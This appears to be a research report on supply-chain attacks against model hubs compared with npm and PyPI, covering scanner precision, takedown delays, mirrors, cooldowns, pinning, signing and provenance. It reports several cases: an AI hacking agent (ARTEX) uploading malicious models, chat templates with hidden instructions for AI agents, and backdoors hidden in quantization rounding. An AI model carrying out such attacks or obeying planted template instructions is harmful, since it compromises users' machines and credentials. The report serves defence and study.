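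An attacker can also leave the pickle scanner nothing to inspect. In the November 2026 case that JFrog investigated, the attacker used ARTEX, an AI hacking agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent's first fake model carried the same malicious code in two pickle files and in custom Python code, and had a malicious chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's API key and database password.

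The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to learn how the loading software handled them. Its second fake model had no weights and therefore no pickle files. The model still contained malicious code that would run if a user turned on trust_remote_code, but Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

Other attackers in 2026 also put their code outside pickle files. The fake Qwen2 models had cryptocurrency miners in their custom model code. Mir2k's trojan was in two GGUF files, and ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker compressed it in one of them. A scanner that reads only pickle files would have found nothing wrong with any of these models.

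These cases partly support the forecast that malicious models would be better hidden than npm packages because Hugging Face scans uploads. Most of the attackers did little to scramble their code, and instead either put it in a kind of file that the best-known scanners didn't check or asked the user to run it. Guo and colleagues describe the same behaviour on npm, where attackers tend to abandon a technique that scanners catch and move to a part of the package that the scanners don't inspect.

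### A million uploads

A hypothetical scanner that checks a million uploads with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate illustrates the effect of rarity. MalHug's 2024 results imply about 129 malicious models per million. The PyPI trial by Montaruli and colleagues found 216 malicious releases among 91,949, or about 2,350 per million.

| | At MalHug's rate for models | At the PyPI trial's rate |
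|---|---|---|
| Malicious uploads | 129 | 2,350 |
| Malicious uploads caught | 116 | 2,115 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 998 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 10% | 68% |

About two in three of the same scanner's alerts would be correct on PyPI, compared with one in ten on the model hub. These rates depend heavily on the assumed number of malicious uploads. If the PyPI estimate included only the 92 releases that the detector caught at its strictest setting, it would be about 1,000 malicious uploads per million, and 47% of the alerts would be correct.

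The two columns aren't quite comparable, because MalHug's figure comes from models that had accumulated over years, while the PyPI figure comes from new releases. Hugging Face had also already removed some malware before MalHug's count. The rate among new models is therefore probably higher than 129 per million, which would make the scanner's alerts on a hub more reliable than they appear in the table. Both figures count only detected malware.

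The real detector in the PyPI trial did worse than the hypothetical scanner, with a recall of 43% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At those rates, only about 5% of alerts would be correct if malicious repositories were as rare as MalHug found.

A scanner with low precision can still be useful if it raises few enough alerts for reviewers to read. Hugging Face gained roughly a million public models a year between July 2024 and November 2026. At that pace, 1,000 false alarms per million models would mean about 20 a week, which even PyPI's volunteers might have managed. A 1% false-positive rate would mean nearly 200 a week, and Pickleball's 20.2% rate would mean about 4,000. The hub would also have to rescan repositories whenever their publishers changed them, since an attacker can add the harmful part later, as Mir2k did.

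A hub can reduce false alarms by narrowing the search. Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,386 datasets, but only 6,578 of those datasets had a script. If the hypothetical scanner could raise a false alarm on any dataset, about 4% of its alerts would be right. If it examined only the scripts, 55% would be right. Publishers could make such searches easier by following ReversingLabs' advice to keep any code a model needs separate from its stored weights, where both scanners and people can read it.

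## How quickly are malicious uploads removed, and what happens to the copies?

When scanners miss a malicious upload, it stays available until somebody notices it and the registry or hub takes it down. The fifth regularity from package registries is that copies of a package remain after its listing is removed. If this holds for model hubs, a quick takedown will protect people who haven't yet downloaded a malicious model but do little for those who have.

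Four intervals determine how long an upload can do harm:

- publication to detection, when a person or scanner first recognises it as malicious
- detection to report, when the registry or hub learns of it
- report to removal, when new users can no longer get it there
- removal to the disappearance of the last copy

A registry directly controls only the time from report to removal, and the best figures cover that interval. Published timelines often treat detection and reporting as one step, because few people record when they first became suspicious.

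### Popular packages and slow takedowns

A malicious upload's total downloads are roughly its download rate multiplied by the time it stays available. A popular package can therefore do great harm even if the registry removes it within hours.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes such a case. Attackers obtained publishing tokens through an exploited dependency, the security scanner Trivy. They used the tokens to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, and of another package, telnyx. The malware ran during installation and stole credentials.

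The LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded over 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. At the average rate, about 62,000 downloads had happened by then, so even removing the releases as soon as that report arrived would have prevented only about half the total.

Less popular malware can stay up for years. Toda and Mori mention a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and had been on the registry since March 2021 when it was discovered in November 2024. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports on the MALFEX campaign, in which attackers had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

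| Upload | Time available | Downloads | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 | About 780 a minute |
| Amazon credential thief on PyPI | About 44 months | 37,100 | About 28 a day |
| Eight MALFEX packages on npm | Up to about 38 months | 40,000 | About 35 a day in total |
| Fake Qwen2 model with a reverse shell | At least 3 days | 108 | About 36 a day |

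The attackers may have published some of the MALFEX packages long after August 2023, so the daily rate in the table is only a rough minimum, but the malicious LiteLLM releases would still have passed the campaign's total downloads in under an hour. The fake Qwen2 model was downloaded about as often per day as the slow-moving packages. It did less damage than they could have mainly because somebody found it sooner.

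### How PyPI became faster

Ohm and colleagues calculated that the malicious packages in their 2015–2019 collection were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. For most of that time, the registries' operators did not know anything was wrong.

PyPI was also slow to organise its response. According to its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), people reported malware by emailing an address that forwarded to four administrators. One of them would read the message, inspect the package and its owner's history, usually remove the package, and reply to the sender. In 2024, PyPI added a button for reporting malware.

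That year PyPI's safety engineer began to measure the time from a project's creation to the first report separately from the time administrators took to remove it. According to PyPI (2024), the total fell from "months-and-days to hours-and-minutes". Administrators took about 6,000 minutes (just over four days) to handle one report because it arrived around the Fourth of July weekend.

These measurements cover only malware that somebody had found. When PyPI published them in August 2024, the package that stole Amazon credentials was still on the registry, and nobody noticed it for another three months. Any average of removal times has this problem, because the malware that stays up longest enters the data last.

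In August 2024, PyPI also introduced quarantine, which stops people from installing a project but keeps its files and history so that an administrator can restore it after a false alarm. PyPI (2024) explains that removal is practically irreversible and that one full-time security employee could not investigate every report at once. The Hacker News (2025) reports that PyPI quarantined about 140 projects in roughly the first six months and later removed all but one. If the exception was a false alarm, fewer than 1% of the quarantines were mistakes.

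In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24. The remaining reports, around 160, took up to four days. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that a fast response helps only after detection, and gives the example of malicious releases of the num2words package, which were on PyPI for hours before anyone reported them.

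PyPI now gets 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to scan them. It gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. Telnyx was quarantined this way 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report. LiteLLM took 1 hour and 12 minutes, and PyPI credits 13 reports from worried users with speeding up its review. Automatic quarantine may not have saved time for telnyx, but it can work when no administrator is available, which would have helped over that holiday weekend in 2024.

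### How long malicious models stayed online

The public record for model hubs consists of individual cases. These are the ones from 2026 with usable dates:

| Malicious models | Uploaded | Discovered | Removed or disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell | 27 March | 30 March | After a report on 30 March |
| Six fakes from the anthfu account | 24 April | About 7 May | No date given |
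| Fake Privacy Filter | No date given | 7 May | By 8 May |
| Qwen2 cryptocurrency miners | From September | By late October | In stages, with one copy still online on about 31 October |
| Fakes from the ARTEX agent | 24 November | 24 November | 24 November |
| Mir2k's two models | 22 and 24 November | 26 November | 27 or 28 November |

Only the ARTEX and Mir2k cases have dates for both upload and removal. The ARTEX agent's fakes were online for less than a day and the older Mir2k model for five or six days. The anthfu models and some of the cryptocurrency miners probably stayed online longer. The fake Privacy Filter reached about 244,000 counted downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer doesn't say how long it was online in total.

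Hugging Face seems to act quickly on reports. It disabled all 13 of the ARTEX agent's repositories on the day they appeared, and in 2025 it removed two models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs reporting them. PyPI acted on 92% of its reports within 24 hours.

Detection seems less dependable. HiddenLayer found the anthfu models about 13 days after they were uploaded, and only because it was investigating a more conspicuous fake. The reverse-shell model stayed up for three days although its file was about 30,000 times smaller than a real model of the kind it claimed to be, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. The hub's scanners had either passed it or not yet finished scanning it. Large files can also escape the hub's malware scan, which covers only files under 2 GB, according to Hugging Face documentation cited in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen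 auf Hugging Face* (2026).

The table contains only cases that a researcher or security company thought worth writing about, while PyPI's percentages cover every malware report it processed. The table also leaves out malicious models that nobody has found yet, and some models may last much longer than those listed. The oldest of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found in their 2024 search dated from March 2022. But they searched Ant Group's copy of the hub, so Hugging Face might already have deleted some of those models.

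Upload dates are also less informative on a hub than on PyPI, where a publisher can't overwrite a released file. Mir2k's models became much more dangerous on 26 November, when the attacker changed their chat templates. To measure detection times properly, a hub would have to count from each change to a repository.

In the cryptocurrency-mining campaign, 19 more repositories appeared within days of the first deletions. When Antipov wrote about the campaign at the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but another account still offered a copy of it.

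### What download counts leave out

Düzgün's headline presents the 2,428 downloads of the five GGUF models as more than 2,400 victims, although Düzgün notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and an automated system may download it each time the system starts. Attackers can also inflate the count, as the operator of the fake Privacy Filter almost certainly did.

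Even a real download may not infect anyone. The fake Privacy Filter delivered a program that worked only on Windows. The cryptocurrency miners needed trust_remote_code to be enabled, and Mir2k's trojan worked only if the user copied a command from the model's answer.

Düzgün concludes that the number of affected users can't exceed the number of downloads. That is probably true here but isn't guaranteed, since a team can put one downloaded file on many machines. The download count also leaves out copies on other hubs.

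The LiteLLM count of 119,000 downloads is more informative because it includes only the malicious releases, and the malware ran as soon as someone installed them. But automated build machines often reinstall the same package many times a day, so the number of infected computers could be lower.

Evidence from the attackers' side is often better, but it is available only when researchers can see where the malware sends its results. The ARTEX agent's malware was supposed to save stolen data in two places on Hugging Face, and ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog found both empty. Pluto Security saw nine machines start mining for the Qwen2 attacker.

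### Copies that outlive the listing

A mirror can keep serving malware after the registry removes it, unless the mirror's operator also copies the deletion. Ohm and colleagues built their collection partly from such leftover copies.

Model hubs have a similar problem because several of them can host the same file. The other three models in Düzgün's report came from an account called timdedid, and their templates contained hidden instructions for AI agents. Hugging Face disabled all three. But on 29 November, KIberblick found that Ollama still offered a model from an account with the same name, and that it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick also found that the files on the two hubs had the same SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes.

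Ollama could have blocked the file by its matching fingerprint, without analysing it, if the two hubs had exchanged lists of malicious files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that the three timdedid models on Hugging Face were identical, so one fingerprint would have covered all four copies. Fingerprint matching fails once someone converts or fine-tunes a model, because the new file has a different fingerprint.

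Defenders can sometimes disable surviving copies by shutting down a server the malware needs. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a page on a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change the malware without editing the repository, but deleting the page would have stopped every copy of the script from fetching commands. The researcher who found the reverse-shell model reported it to Amazon as well as Hugging Face, because the attacker's server was in Amazon's cloud.

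Mir2k's trojan is harder to disable this way. The model file contains the complete program, so the trojan needs no download to start. It contacts its operator through Tor, an anonymity network that hides the server's location.

Hubs can't delete copies on users' own machines. Deleting the model isn't enough if its code has already run. Antipov warns that a server may still have a backdoor after its owner removes the cryptocurrency miner. HiddenLayer advises people who ran the fake Privacy Filter to wipe the computer before logging in to anything from it, and to replace every password and access token stored there.

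### Warning people who already have a copy

Package registries can reach some past users through advisory databases, which are machine-readable public lists of vulnerable or malicious packages. An audit tool compares the package names and versions in a project with the list and warns the developer about any match. PyPI's security advisories include an entry for each of the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, so a developer who installed a malicious release can learn about it from a routine audit even after PyPI has removed the release.

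These databases are incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories did not cover some of the threats in the MALFEX case. A developer could therefore have had the malware even if their audit tool found nothing.

PyPI also publishes each project's status, such as archived or quarantined, in the index that installers read. A tool could use this to warn people about a package they already have. The standard allows PyPI to include a reason for the status, but PyPI did not yet do so (PyPI, 2025).

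Warnings about malicious models are less organised. HiddenLayer, Düzgün and JFrog each published lists of repository names, file fingerprints or detection rules with their reports. ThreatRoundup notes that the ARTEX case has no CVE number. Users have to come across the right article and then search their own disks to learn whether they are affected. KIberblick recommends searching servers, model caches and companies' internal collections, and using fingerprints to find renamed files.

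Existing databases already cover related problems. OSV, for example, lists the malicious PyPI package huggingface-hubs and a flaw in the transformers library. The same kind of database could also list a malicious model by its repository name, version identifier and file fingerprints. Matching those entries to the files people have is harder. A software project usually records its packages in a lockfile, but someone who downloads a single GGUF file may keep no record of where it came from.

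Hugging Face could provide a partial substitute. KIberblick queried the hub's programming interface and learned that the five models had been disabled, so a tool could do the same for every repository in a user's cache. This check wouldn't show why a model was unavailable, and it would miss copies from other hubs.

### Waiting before an update

Users can avoid much short-lived malware by not installing very new releases, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. With a three-day cooldown, an installer ignores any release less than three days old and installs the newest one that is old enough. The installer uv already had such a setting when PyPI published its incident report, and the developers of pip were about to add one.

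A three-day wait would have protected users from the LiteLLM and telnyx releases, which PyPI quarantined within four hours, but not from the package that stole Amazon credentials, which was on PyPI for more than three years.

Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing them with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. By default, Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, don't apply the cooldown to security updates.

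Another possible weakness is that cooldowns depend on somebody else finding the malware first. If the 13 people who reported LiteLLM had all been waiting three days, PyPI might have learned of the attack later. Security companies scan new releases without waiting, so cooldowns should still work if most developers adopt them. They will work less well against attacks that only become visible when a real user runs the package.

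On a model hub, a user can wait by choosing a saved version of the repository that is at least a week old. Among the cases in the table, waiting a week would have avoided the ARTEX and Mir2k models and probably the reverse-shell model. A week might not have been enough for the anthfu models, which nobody had found after twelve days. Three days would have been too short even for the older Mir2k model.

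Waiting to adopt a new version is probably less risky for models than for packages. A week-old version of a package may contain a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, while week-old weights usually work as well as they did before. The library that loads the weights is itself a package, however, so postponing its security fixes is still risky.

### Pinning a version

The LiteLLM attack roughly shows how much pinning an exact version helps. Based on the package's normal rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs during the attack fetched the newest version. The others presumably requested an older version and were safe.

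PyPI recommends a lockfile that records the version number and fingerprint of every package archive. The installer can then reject an altered file even if its name and version match, which matters to people who use mirrors. The common command pip freeze lists only names and versions, so its output doesn't provide this protection.

For models, KIberblick recommends recording the saved version's identifier and the file's SHA-256 hash, and sharing that exact file within a team. Anyone who wants a newer version should repeat the check. ThreatRoundup similarly advises users to read custom model code before pinning it.

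A matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed. Someone who pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have avoided the template with instructions to run the trojan, but would have kept the trojan. A pinned model in a local cache can also keep loading normally after the hub disables the repository. Companies that pin models therefore need to check their stored copies against new reports, because they won't necessarily see an error when a model turns out to be malicious.

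## Do signing and provenance attestation work for model weights?

A signature ties a file to a named identity, which a fingerprint can't do. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of the file's source and of how and where it was built. npm and PyPI have used both long enough for attackers to find the limits of both, so the registries' experience helps in judging what signatures and attestations could do for models.

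### From a hash to a signature

A package or model usually consists of several files, and a publisher can sign them all at once:

1. A signing program calculates a hash of each file, the same kind of fingerprint that a lockfile contains.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
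4. The user downloads the files, the manifest and the signature, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
5. The user's computer hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

An attacker who changes a file must also update the manifest to match. That invalidates the signature, and creating a new valid one requires the private key.

The weak point of signing is the key, because the publisher has to keep the private key secret for years and users have to know which public key belongs to the publisher. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older signing system. When PyPI (2024) reviewed them, it found many that neither it nor its users could verify. It now checks every attestation at upload and rejects any that fails.

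Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the steps. The publisher, or an automated build acting for a project, first proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to this identity. The publisher signs the files, and the signature goes into a public log. Users check the log instead of keeping a collection of trusted keys.

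People who verify a model's signature still have to know whose identity to expect. The owner of a fake account can sign a fake model under that account's name, and the signature will be valid.

### Trusted publishing and the SLSA levels

Trusted publishing replaces upload tokens with the same kind of short-lived identity. The maintainer registers a code repository and a release workflow (the script that builds and publishes the package) with npm. When the workflow runs, it sends npm proof of its identity and receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions in return, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers*. The project's settings then contain no permanent token for an attacker to steal.

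A release published this way can also carry provenance, which records the repository, workflow, branch and exact version of the source code. The quality of that record depends on the machine that produces it, so a standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build systems. Two of its levels matter here.

At level 2, the build runs on a hosted service that signs the provenance, so an impostor can't produce a record that points to somebody else's repository. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in a cache that another uses, change the other build's environment, or reach the key that signs provenance. According to the SLSA project, moving from level 2 to level 3 shifts users' trust from each developer who can influence the build to the platform.

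### How many packages have provenance

PyPI's attestations became official in November 2024, when 20 of its top 360 packages had them, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, a post on Python's discussion forum. Sigstore expected adoption to grow because projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub release tool produce attestations by default. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation. More than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of uploads (PyPI).

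The share of packages with attestations is much lower when unmaintained packages are counted. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the latest release of each package on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Crates.io, the Rust registry. Only 2.0% to 6.6% had an attestation, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages that release regularly and found provenance on 51.4% of the popular npm packages and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones. The projects that release most often are the most likely to have an automated workflow that produces provenance.

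Provenance protects users only if a program checks it. In November 2025 the installer pnpm added an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule is meant to catch an attacker who steals a maintainer's account and uploads a package by hand, as happened to the popular package axios in March 2026.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 of the releases, all from the five attacks on packages that already had provenance or similar evidence. The attackers could probably have got 15 of these 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own. In a larger set of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier evidence for the rule to compare with. A one-day cooldown alone would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases.

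The rule also blocked legitimate software, stopping 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing. Fourteen of those failures came from one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A similar rule for models would have the same problem whenever a laboratory signed some releases and forgot to sign others.

### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious npm releases across 42 packages of TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. All 84 had valid provenance. Unit 42 describes how the attackers used TanStack's own release process without stealing a password or token beforehand:

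1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code from a copy of the project. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the proposed code with access to the main project's cache.
2. That code put 1.1 gigabytes of altered packages in the cache, under the label that the release workflow would later look up. They stayed there unused for about eight hours.
3. A maintainer made an ordinary change to the project, which started the release workflow. It loaded the altered packages and ran the attackers' programs.
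4. Those programs searched the build machine's memory, found the short-lived identity token and used it to publish straight to npm.

TanStack's tests failed during this run, so the workflow never reached its own publishing step. npm accepted the releases anyway because the token was genuine. The first 84 releases took six minutes. By the end of the day, the worm had spread to 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* shows that the attack also harmed companies that only used the packages.

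Unit 42 called this the first documented worm to publish malicious npm packages with valid provenance at SLSA level 3. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance meets level 2, and the build broke all three isolation rules for level 3. A platform that followed those rules would have kept the altered packages out of the release workflow's cache.

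That defence of the standard is fair, but it would have been little help to a developer who took valid provenance as a sign of safety. The SLSA project concedes that provenance can't show whether the code that ran was the code the maintainers intended to run, and that even a user who required the right repository, workflow and build service would have accepted the malicious releases. It also concedes that the setting that let an outsider's code run is outside the standard's scope. The project suggests comparing failed workflow runs with new releases. Both runs that published malware ended in failure, so a monitor that did this could have detected the problem within minutes.

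### Later malware with valid provenance

In June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish more than 30 malicious packages from temporary branches, one of which existed for about a second. The packages had valid provenance (BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026)). In September the operator of a malware loader called GHAPPIER used a maintainer's account to change a package's release workflow and publish a malicious version, which also had valid provenance, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026).

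Level 3 isolation would probably not have stopped either attack, because the attackers had permission to change what the build did. Checking the branch would have caught the Red Hat packages. According to BoostSecurity, npm checks that the repository and the workflow's file name match the registered ones, but it ignores the branch unless the project sets up an optional restriction. The public provenance record included the temporary branch's name, but nothing checked it. The GHAPPIER attacker worked on the main branch, so a branch check would not have caught that attack.

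Even without counting ChainDrop, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. As permanent tokens become rarer, attackers have more reason to take over the accounts and workflows that can publish without them.

Staged publishing, where maintainers have turned it on, addresses this better than provenance does, because a person has to approve each release. Since September 2026, maintainers have been able to approve a staged release only after npm's malware scan finishes (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

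Provenance has been more useful after attacks, because an accurate record of a bad build can show where the build went wrong. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the compromised ultralytics package had attestations, which let investigators trace what the attackers had done.

### A standard for signing models

Google (2023) proposed using Sigstore and SLSA for models as well as packages. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as working with models of any format or size. The signature format became a specification in June 2025.

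*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher signs a single manifest containing the hashes of all the model's files. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers can sign through Sigstore or with keys they already have.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why a single manifest suits models. A repository often holds the same model in several formats, and a manifest lets someone who downloads only the safetensors files check just those. A computer can also hash many files at once, or split a very large file and hash the parts separately.

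The manifest needs to cover every file that affects the model, including the configuration, the chat template and any custom model code. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs only the weights, because the attacker can change the template without breaking the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable.

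### Who signs models and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to do this at scale. Signing is easier for Nvidia than for Hugging Face, though, because Nvidia signs its own models and doesn't need thousands of outside publishers to start signing theirs.

Automatic checking is further behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on server clusters. When KServe fetches a model from Hugging Face or ordinary cloud storage, it accepts whatever files arrive. An add-on can check signatures, but an operator has to install it and choose which services it covers. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

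That example covers only one system, not every hub and loading library, but it is consistent with the instructions for the OpenSSF tool, where the user runs a separate command and enters the identity they expect. In late 2026, checking a model's signature still appears to be a step that careful users choose to take.

The time hashing takes doesn't explain this. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas rereading the files afterwards to hash them adds up to 53%. The harder problem is deciding what to do with models that have no signature. A loading library that refused them would presumably reject most models on Hugging Face, but if it accepted them, an attacker could leave the signature out.

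A check at download also misses later changes. KServe's servers can share a storage area with other programs, which could alter a model after the check. CoSAI therefore recommends checking the model again just before loading it into memory.

### Which attacks a signature would stop

Suppose that the major laboratories signed their models and that loading libraries checked for the expected signer. Applied to the attacks on hubs described earlier, this would have mixed results:

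| Attack | Would the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter from another account | Yes, if the user's software required OpenAI's signature |
| An attacker registers an abandoned account name and recreates its models | Yes, if the software remembered who had signed the originals |
| Somebody alters a model on a mirror or in a local cache | Yes |
| An attacker steals a publisher's hub token | Yes, unless the attacker can also sign as the publisher |
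| An attacker takes over the publisher's own release process, as at TanStack | No |
| Mir2k's "uncensored" models with a hidden trojan | No, because the attacker was the publisher and could have signed them |

Signing may be most valuable as protection against a compromised hub. After the July 2026 breach, users had to rely on Hugging Face's statement that it had found no tampering with public models, because they had no signatures to check.

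If a model is signed, a hub can't change it without detection by users who check the signature. This also applies to mirrors, since a signature is the same wherever the file is stored. A user could download a model from an unfamiliar hub and still check that the laboratory that made it had signed it. But CoSAI overstates the protection when it argues that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. A malicious hub could remove the signature and fool users who don't require one, or offer an old signed version with a known flaw.

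### Why training is not like a build

For packages, an outsider can sometimes test a provenance record by repeating the build. If the same source code produces the same package on an independent machine, nobody added anything between the source and the release. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages.

Rebuilding a release from source and checking that it matches the original is difficult even for packages. Solarin and colleagues tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages. They could rebuild and compare about half of the npm packages without provenance, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched except for harmless details. Overall, about 27% of the sampled npm packages without provenance matched, compared with about 53% of those with it. Most of the difference came from better habits in the projects that publish provenance. The records themselves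 added at most 3.6 percentage points on any of the four registries. Typical failures involved an unrecorded version of a build tool or a file that the release workflow had generated.

Training is the closest thing a model has to a build. The "source" is the training data plus the code and settings that turned it into weights. Laboratories often keep the data secret, so outsiders can't repeat the training. Even if the data were public, retraining a large model would take an enormous amount of computing, whereas many packages build in minutes.

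Even someone with the data and the computers would be unlikely to get identical weights. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves a vast number of sums, divided among processors that may not always combine them in the same order.

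In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) met this problem in a far smaller calculation. They ran a trained model on a public sample of text to measure which weights mattered most, then compared the results with someone else's published measurements. They used the same model, text and software version, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, which is harmless for most purposes but changes every hash.

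If a rerun of training produces different weights, that doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model, because the weights would differ with or without a subtle alteration.

A model's source is also harder to judge than a package's. A reviewer can, at least in principle, read a package's code and notice an instruction to steal passwords, but even an accurate record of a model's training data doesn't show whether somebody poisoned the data.

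### Each conversion breaks the signature

Conversion to GGUF changes a model's weights, so the laboratory's signature no longer applies to the files that many people run at home.

Most conversions use quantization, which shrinks the model by replacing precise numbers with small codes. For example, a converter might choose a scale of 0.05 for a block of weights. A weight of 0.37 is about 7 times that scale, so the file stores 7, and the program that runs the model reads it back as 0.35. Every weight has changed slightly, and a malicious converter could make further changes among them.

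Whoever converts a model file can sign the new file, but the signature would show only who converted it, and a malicious converter could sign a backdoored file. To show that the new file is a faithful copy, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results. Conversion, unlike training, takes little enough compute for outsiders to repeat.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether the conversion to GGUF could be repeated. For 148 of them, the original weights and other inputs appeared to be public. But none recorded enough about the conversion software and the machine it ran on to meet the researchers' standard for repeating the conversion. The GGUF format has no standard field for this information, and only 19 of the model descriptions named the software version.

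They then tried to reproduce eight converted files from four repositories. Using only what the descriptions disclosed, they matched one. They matched seven on an ordinary PC processor after working out two missing details:

- The publisher had kept some parts of the models more precise than others, and the descriptions gave only a general label for the format.
- Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice. This can change the scale that the converter chooses for a block, and so the codes in the file.

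The eighth file came from older software whose output also depended on the exact processor. Liu and Tsai matched five of the eight files on a different type of processor. They got the missing precision settings from the published files, as outsiders often can, but a repeatable standard would need publishers to state them.

One compiler setting removed the rounding difference in the main tests, with almost no effect on the model's quality. As of September 2026, the setting was not the default in llama.cpp, the program most of these conversions depend on.

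Exact matches matter because an attacker can hide changes among small differences. When the verifier had to allow for several possible machines, an attacker could change about 0.2% of the weights by one step each, roughly two million changes in the model tested, without the changes being distinguishable from ordinary rounding differences. Most random changes of that size would do little. But by choosing changes deliberately, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", while keeping every change below the level their statistical test could detect.

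### Partial remedies for models

One remedy is to attest to the training process without repeating it. CoSAI suggests that a laboratory sign a statement of the process and inputs that produced a model. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) adds that the laboratory could put hashes of its training data in a public log before training. The laboratory could then keep the data secret but later prove to an auditor that it had not swapped the dataset for a cleaner one.

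The hashes alone wouldn't prove that training used that data and nothing else. To prove that, the training machines would have to produce the record themselves, using hardware that prevents even the laboratory's own staff from easily falsifying it. Kliukovkin cites a research system called Atlas that uses trusted hardware and public logs to attest a model's whole life cycle. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that developers still lack an efficient way to bind evidence about training data to the models derived from it. The TanStack problem would also remain, since an accurate record of a compromised training run wouldn't make the model safe.

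A second remedy is signed lineage. The laboratory signs the original model, and anyone who fine-tunes it signs the new version together with the original's hash. Anyone who converts the fine-tuned model to another format signs the converted file together with the fine-tuned model's hash. Users could then trace a small GGUF file back to the laboratory.

Lineage could also help with recalls, because a chain of signatures, unlike a fingerprint, would let a hub find the registered descendants of a model that turned out to be malicious. However, the chain ends at the first person who doesn't sign, and each link is only the signer's claim. Even a signer who fine-tunes a model to add a backdoor can truthfully record which model they started from.

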